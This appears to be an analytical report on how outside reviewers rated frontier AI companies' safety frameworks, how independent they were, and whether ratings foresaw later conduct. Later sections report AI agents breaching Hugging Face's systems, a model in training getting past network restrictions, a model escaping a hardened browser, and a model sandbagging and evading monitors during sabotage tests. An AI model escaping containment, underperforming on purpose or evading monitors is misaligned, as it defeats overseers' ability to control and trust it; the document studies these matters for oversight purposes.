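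Leaving out the zeros raises Google DeepMind's average for decision-making from 13% to 50% and moves it from last to second. This would be a bad way to score a framework, because a company could raise its average by deleting its weakest passages, and the 50% is based on only one criterion. But the 13% is an equally poor guide to what the company does. The framework doesn't mention three of the practices, and if each could be anything from absent to perfect, the company's true average could be anywhere from 13% to 88%.

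Giving a company zero for what it hasn't published is right when judging its public promises, since nobody can hold it to an unpublished rule. But this confuses missing evidence with missing precautions when judging its conduct, so it is better to ask the company what it does. xAI had published almost nothing when SaferAI gave it a zero, but it told the Future of Life Institute in a survey response that it was writing a framework and had already set thresholds restricting deployment, for expert-level virology and for cyberattacks that endanger critical infrastructure. The panel still failed xAI's framework, which is fair, since survey answers are hard to verify, but xAI got the highest transparency score of the six companies.

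### Which disagreements come from different versions?

Some verdicts on single clauses differed because reviewers read different versions of a policy, but this explains none of the main disagreements about ranking. In March 2024, Anderson-Samways and colleagues found almost nothing in Anthropic's policy about telling governments when a model became dangerous. Nine months later, the index's evidence sheet listed a promise to notify the US government if a model required the ASL-3 safeguards, and an outside review of Anthropic's procedures about once a year. Both descriptions were accurate because Anthropic had replaced its policy in between. The change probably helps explain why the panel thought Anthropic had done the most about external oversight. Anthropic ranked first with both versions, in SaferAI's ratings of the old one and the index's assessment of the new one.

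### How independent were the reviews?

The reviewers had many links to each other and some to the companies.

- **Shared people.** Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch, was also one of the named authors when Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored the companies in 2023. They thanked Jonas Schuett, later a co-author of the Centre for the Governance of AI's rubric, for his comments. Bengio endorsed SaferAI's ratings and then sat on the index's panel.
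- **A close-knit panel.** Bengio founded the Montreal research institute Mila, where Krueger and Maharaj were core members. Krueger also belonged to the Berkeley centre that Russell directs.
- **Shared material.** The Future of Life Institute drew on work by METR and the Centre for the Governance of AI to structure its frameworks category, and named SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch among its inspirations. Its evidence sheet even links to TIME's article on SaferAI's ratings in the entry on xAI. In summer 2025 its panel received score sheets that appear to be SaferAI's own.
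- **Money.** Jaan Tallinn, one of SaferAI's main funders, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021.
- **Ties to the companies.** Kasirzadeh, another panellist, had been a visiting researcher at Google and an intern at DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI had both given METR access to models before release.

None of this shows that anyone skewed a score. Tallinn's investment is the most awkward of these facts because SaferAI ranked Anthropic first. But SaferAI also publicly attacked Anthropic's second policy and later lowered Anthropic's score. Kasirzadeh was one of seven panellists, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether she graded Google DeepMind more generously than the others did. METR depends on companies for access to their models, which would be a reason to avoid ranking them, but it had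 also helped invent the kind of policy it was describing and wanted other companies to adopt it.

The links matter more for how much weight to give the reviewers' agreement. If several people measure something separately, their mistakes tend to cancel out. If they share a source, they share its mistakes, and a fourth opinion adds little to the third. For *n* reviewers whose errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ with each other, the number of fully independent reviews that would be equally reliable is

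*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The 2023 review, SaferAI's ratings, the index and AI Lab Watch all put Anthropic first. If, hypothetically, their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the four would provide as much evidence as 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent reviews, and adding more reviewers of the same kind would never raise that figure above 2. Nobody has measured the real correlation, and it surely differs between pairs. If the index's panel relied on SaferAI's marks, the correlation must have been high between SaferAI's July 2025 ratings and the index's framework grades that month, so their agreement in placing Google DeepMind's framework behind the other two adds little evidence.

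The reviewers' disagreement about second place is mildly reassuring, because it suggests they didn't simply copy each other. But they shared an idea of what a good framework looks like. METR's founders developed the if-then approach, Anthropic was the first company to adopt it, and METR's work then helped shape the index's criteria. Anthropic's text may have scored well partly because it and the criteria came from the same source. That wouldn't make the criteria wrong, but a review by people with no stake in the approach, such as insurers or nuclear regulators, would be more informative than another scorecard from the same group.

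## Did the reviews change the frameworks or foresee what the companies did?

Several changes in the later frameworks match what reviewers had asked for. OpenAI's revision is the easiest to compare with a review, but OpenAI does not credit any review for its changes. The 2024 scores were poor predictors of what the companies did next, though some of the reviewers' specific warnings were much more accurate.

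### SaferAI's ten recommendations

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, fifteen months after SaferAI wrote *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. The table compares SaferAI's ten recommendations with OpenAI's new text.

| SaferAI's recommendation | OpenAI's second version | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the likelihood and severity of harm at each level | Describes the harm behind each threshold, but not its likelihood | Partly |
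| 2. Put outsiders on the advisory group | Keeps an internal group, which may ask for outside opinions | No |
| 3. Measure safety culture | Says nothing on this | No |
| 4. Share incident reports with other companies | Sets up no such system | No |
| 5. Lower the thresholds | Lowers some and raises others | Mixed |
| 6. Set detailed security goals | Lists two pages of practices, but not which attackers they must stop | Partly |
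| 7. Explain how mitigations work | Describes types of safeguard and ways to measure each | Yes |
| 8. Publish test results | Promises this for major releases, with redactions | Yes |
| 9. Say what makes a test a good guide to risk | Requires test versions that almost never refuse, and sets scores in advance that signal danger | Partly |
| 10. Plan for improvements made after training | Treats each result as a lower bound and retests "as needed" | Partly |

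OpenAI also removed features that SaferAI had praised. It dropped the search for unknown dangers and the test at every doubling of effective compute, and it "deprioritized" safety drills in favour of continuous attacks on its own safeguards. It kept the board's power to reverse a decision.

OpenAI made some thresholds stricter and others looser. In 2023, a model was "critical" for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". Now it only has to do so "in many hardened real-world critical systems", which is close to the change Mowshowitz had asked for. But self-replication, formerly "critical", no longer has a threshold. For automated research, OpenAI's 2023 example of "critical" was a model that finds a twofold efficiency gain on its own. The new threshold is a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months.

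Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had also removed mass manipulation and disinformation from the framework. OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm and that it will deal with the problem through its usage rules. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the framework now applies only to specific dangers that someone has already named and can measure.

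OpenAI had its own reasons for the revision. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a sharper focus on the risks that matter most and stronger requirements for safeguards. In the framework itself, OpenAI adds that it now releases models more often, and that reasoning models can gain new abilities with less training than before. If so, growth in training compute has become a worse guide to when a model needs testing. That may be why OpenAI dropped the doubling rule, though it does not give this as a reason.

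### Who got the credit?

The footnotes in OpenAI's new framework name two influences, both competitors. OpenAI writes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. It also mentions "relevant publications from external researchers" without naming any. These could include SaferAI's list, but nothing in the text confirms this.

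The 2023 beta acknowledges other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and links to METR's post on the idea. Anthropic had also credited METR's founders. It is therefore well documented that METR influenced the companies by inventing the idea, but not that its reviews influenced them. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* finds that all three frameworks still had similar "bones" after their 2025 updates, but the companies could have arrived at similar frameworks by reading each other's policies, without reviewers.

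Other apparent successes can also be explained without the reviews. Anthropic's second policy promised to notify the government in some cases, as Anderson-Samways and colleagues had recommended, but by then Anthropic had signed the Seoul commitments, which asked companies to explain how outsiders are involved. xAI published a draft framework four months after SaferAI gave it a zero, but the Seoul deadline fell at the same time.

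The influence of laws is easier to trace than that of the reviews. OpenAI says it designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's law on frontier AI and to serve as the public summary required by the EU's Code of Practice. This newer document applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as its foundation.

### The European Code of Practice

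Several of the reviewers' criteria appear in the Code. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, compared the Code's second draft with published criticisms of the frameworks. The draft asked companies to describe how a model could cause harm, to define tiers of risk, and to estimate when models might reach them, for example as a range of probabilities. SaferAI had asked OpenAI for similar scenarios and estimates. The Code's rule on acceptable risk also means companies need a standard for what is acceptable, which reviewers had found missing from the frameworks.

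Pistillo writes only that the draft "appears to echo" the reviewers' suggestions. The draft and the suggestions may both have drawn on ordinary risk management, where such requirements are standard. The EU could also have influenced the reviewers, since SaferAI designed its ratings to fit the EU's AI Act. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for companies, links to the Code's safety chapter. It includes sections on risk culture and serious incidents, two subjects on which OpenAI had not followed SaferAI's advice.

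Some people worked on both the reviews and the Code. Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted the Code, and Anderljung, who co-wrote the grading rubric, was vice-chair of another. Reviewers' ideas could have reached the text through them, but this overlap does not show that a particular review led to a particular clause.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic came first in both 2024 ratings, and Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted other companies to copy its promise to pause. In the third version of its policy, in February 2026, Anthropic removed the promise that it would pause even if other companies did not.

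One of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite was that its capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. This is a good argument for new thresholds but a weaker one for dropping the pause, because a company unsure whether a model is dangerous could wait until it knows. But if no test can settle the question, a pause requirement might stop the company indefinitely while its competitors continue.

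Anthropic could do this without breaking its policy because the board could always amend the policy. Titus's warning about the emergency exception was reasonable, but the power to amend mattered more, because it had almost no conditions and the exception had strict ones. METR listed that power among the policies' common elements in 2024, but it received little attention in either of that year's ratings.

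Anthropic has also revised its policy much more often since the first version, which lasted thirteen months. METR's index lists version 3.0 in February 2026, two more in April, another in May, and version 3.4 after that. A reviewer who spends three months on an assessment may finish after the company has replaced the text.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 panel criticised Anthropic and three other companies for weakening their pledges to pause. Anthropic's framework lost its best-known promise that year, yet its grade rose to a B-, from a C+ the previous winter. The panel had partly changed, so the higher grade doesn't prove that its members preferred the new policy. But anyone who followed only the grades would have thought that the framework had improved.

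### OpenAI releases a "Critical" model

OpenAI came third in both 2024 ratings, and its framework got a D- in the index. The framework's 2023 text had an unusually clear rule that allowed OpenAI to deploy a model only if the model's risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI abolished the "medium" grade and called retesting the safeguarded model a "flawed approach". It may now deploy a model with "High" or "Critical" abilities if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A "Critical" model also needs such safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them. As before, the chief executive or a delegate decides.

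This change partly answered the reviewers who had worried that OpenAI would train a model just to pass the retest. It removed the incentive to do that, but it also removed the pass mark. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examines which actions the new text requires and which it only allows or encourages, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

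Another clause lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. The clause is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it still allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards almost to the level of a careless competitor's.

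The rule for "Critical" models came into play in 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI suspends research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. |
| 7 August | OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company cannot rule out "Critical" abilities in a new model, Astra. |
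| 18 August | OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discloses a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release. The largest planned run stays on hold. |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run. |
| 1 September | OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a first for any OpenAI model. |
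| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra. |
| 20 September | A model in training gets past its network restrictions and gains limited internet access. OpenAI halts training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's account. |
| 5 November | OpenAI releases a second "Critical" model to vetted customers, as reported in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. |

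OpenAI's evidence for the rating included an attack in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. The lower threshold of 2025 may have affected the rating. Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI could have argued that "many" systems were not "all software projects". However, the other route to "critical", planning and carrying out new kinds of attack, had not changed.

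OpenAI released Astra because it believed that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that those safeguards might also block legitimate work. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The other 8.5% got through, and the framework gives no number that an outsider could use to judge whether this is low enough. OpenAI also has classifiers, monitoring and account checks behind the refusals, so the 8.5% overstates what an attacker could obtain.

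It is unclear whether Astra would have passed the 2023 rule. OpenAI would have had to show that the safeguarded version performed at "medium", and it had said that restricting access might count towards that. The rule would at least have required OpenAI to publish a grade that people could dispute.

OpenAI's 2025 framework says the company expected to update it before any model reached a "Critical" level, but OpenAI does not seem to have done so. On 18 August it was still planning the revision, according to its own post and to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Two weeks later it assessed Astra against the 2025 definition. The framework sets a security standard for "High" models but none for "Critical" ones. OpenAI described its stricter controls in blog posts instead, so an outsider can't easily tell whether it satisfied the rule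 on halting development before it restarted the large run.

Doubts about whether companies were following their frameworks had begun earlier. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* quotes a former employee as saying of OpenAI's safety procedures, "I could never really tell what we had promised". It also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. SaferAI had praised OpenAI's decision-making structure in 2024, but it could judge only the structure as written.

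Still, OpenAI stopped training more than once, at considerable cost. The July and September pauses followed security failures, not the capability tests the frameworks rely on.

Two warnings from the early readers now look well founded. Wasil and Stein-Perlman had stressed the danger of models used inside the company, and both breaches happened there. OpenAI admits that before July it did not monitor all internal training and test runs in which models used tools. Mowshowitz had argued that safeguards added after training are no help against a model that could escape onto the internet during training. The September model gained only limited access, but it did so during training.

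### Google DeepMind releases first and explains later

Google DeepMind came second in both ratings in 2024, but Stein-Perlman called its framework weak and the index gave it a D-. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 without the safety information that outsiders expected.

Stein-Perlman had identified this weakness when he found no promise in the framework to publish test results. Without such a promise, the release didn't clearly violate the framework. A framework with few commitments is easy to follow, so a company can adhere perfectly to one that scores low. Here the framework's grade was a better warning than the company's second place.

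Google DeepMind initially made the fewest commitments of the three companies. Its later revisions tied safeguards more closely to capabilities but weakened some of those commitments.

### Did the better-rated companies behave better?

Three companies are too few to test whether a rating predicted later conduct. They can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would have a one-in-six chance of matching the order of their conduct. People would also disagree about that order. Anthropic dropped its central promise openly and explained why, OpenAI replaced a pass mark with a judgement but twice halted training, and Google DeepMind quietly softened its wording.

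The scores also did not predict which companies would have security incidents. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic found that its own models had also breached real systems during tests. OpenAI, which scored lowest of the three on transparency in the 2024 index, published detailed accounts of its failures two years later.

The ratings measured what the companies had written or were doing at the time. The cases suggest that readers trying to predict the companies' conduct should have paid more attention to who could change the rules and how easily. Alaga and colleagues' rubric came closest to addressing this, with its questions about incentives and feasibility.

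### Would standard thresholds and safety cases have helped?

In early 2025, Pistillo of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, drew on the reviewers' criticisms to recommend two changes. He cites SaferAI, Titus, Alaga and colleagues, Anderson-Samways and colleagues, and the index, and groups their complaints into three: the frameworks were too vague, too narrow and too hard to verify.

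The first is to replace each company's thresholds with a shared list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous. Companies would agree on a first version through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Standards organisations would then refine it. Every company would test for the same skills, so outsiders could compare the results.

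If a skill is necessary for a dangerous ability, a model without the skill can't have the ability, but a model with the skill may still be harmless. The list would therefore be good for early warnings but produce many false alarms, and a company that had to pause at every one would soon want to change the rule. Even a missing skill is reassuring only if experts are right that there is no other route to the danger.

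Pistillo acknowledges that experts may not agree on the list and that an international standard usually takes about three years. A standard begun when he wrote would arrive in early 2028, long after OpenAI rated Astra "Critical". He proposes starting with whatever the companies already agree on. That seems sensible, but Anthropic's trouble with ambiguous test results suggests that it would be harder to agree on whether a model had passed the list than on the list itself.

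Pistillo also proposes that companies write a safety case before developing a model further, before using it internally and before releasing it. If the case were unconvincing, the company would strengthen its safeguards or stop. He reports the objection that companies may be unable to write good enough cases and may refuse to pause without them. One researcher puts the chance of high-assurance cases below 20%. Another objection is that if safety cases did work, nobody would need the frameworks. Pistillo replies that even an imperfect case lays out the reasoning for others to examine, and that only a framework commits a company in advance to what it will do about future models.

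This half of the proposal has fared better. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It also says OpenAI has held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The post connects the stricter requirements with the Hugging Face incident, so that accident, rather than the reviews, may have prompted them.

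Astra also shows why safety cases address the harder problem. OpenAI easily decided that the model had crossed the threshold, but it was harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, its monitors did not notice, and that it could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules in ordinary tests, and judged the model safe enough to release. A safety case would require a company to explain how it weighs such findings against each other, but under Pistillo's proposal the company would judge its own explanation.

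Outside assessors could make that judgement less private. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces that Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under rules that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. SaferAI had asked for outsiders on the advisory group almost three years earlier. The assessors will see far more than any of the 2024 reviewers did, but under the 2025 framework OpenAI's leadership still decides whether to release a model.
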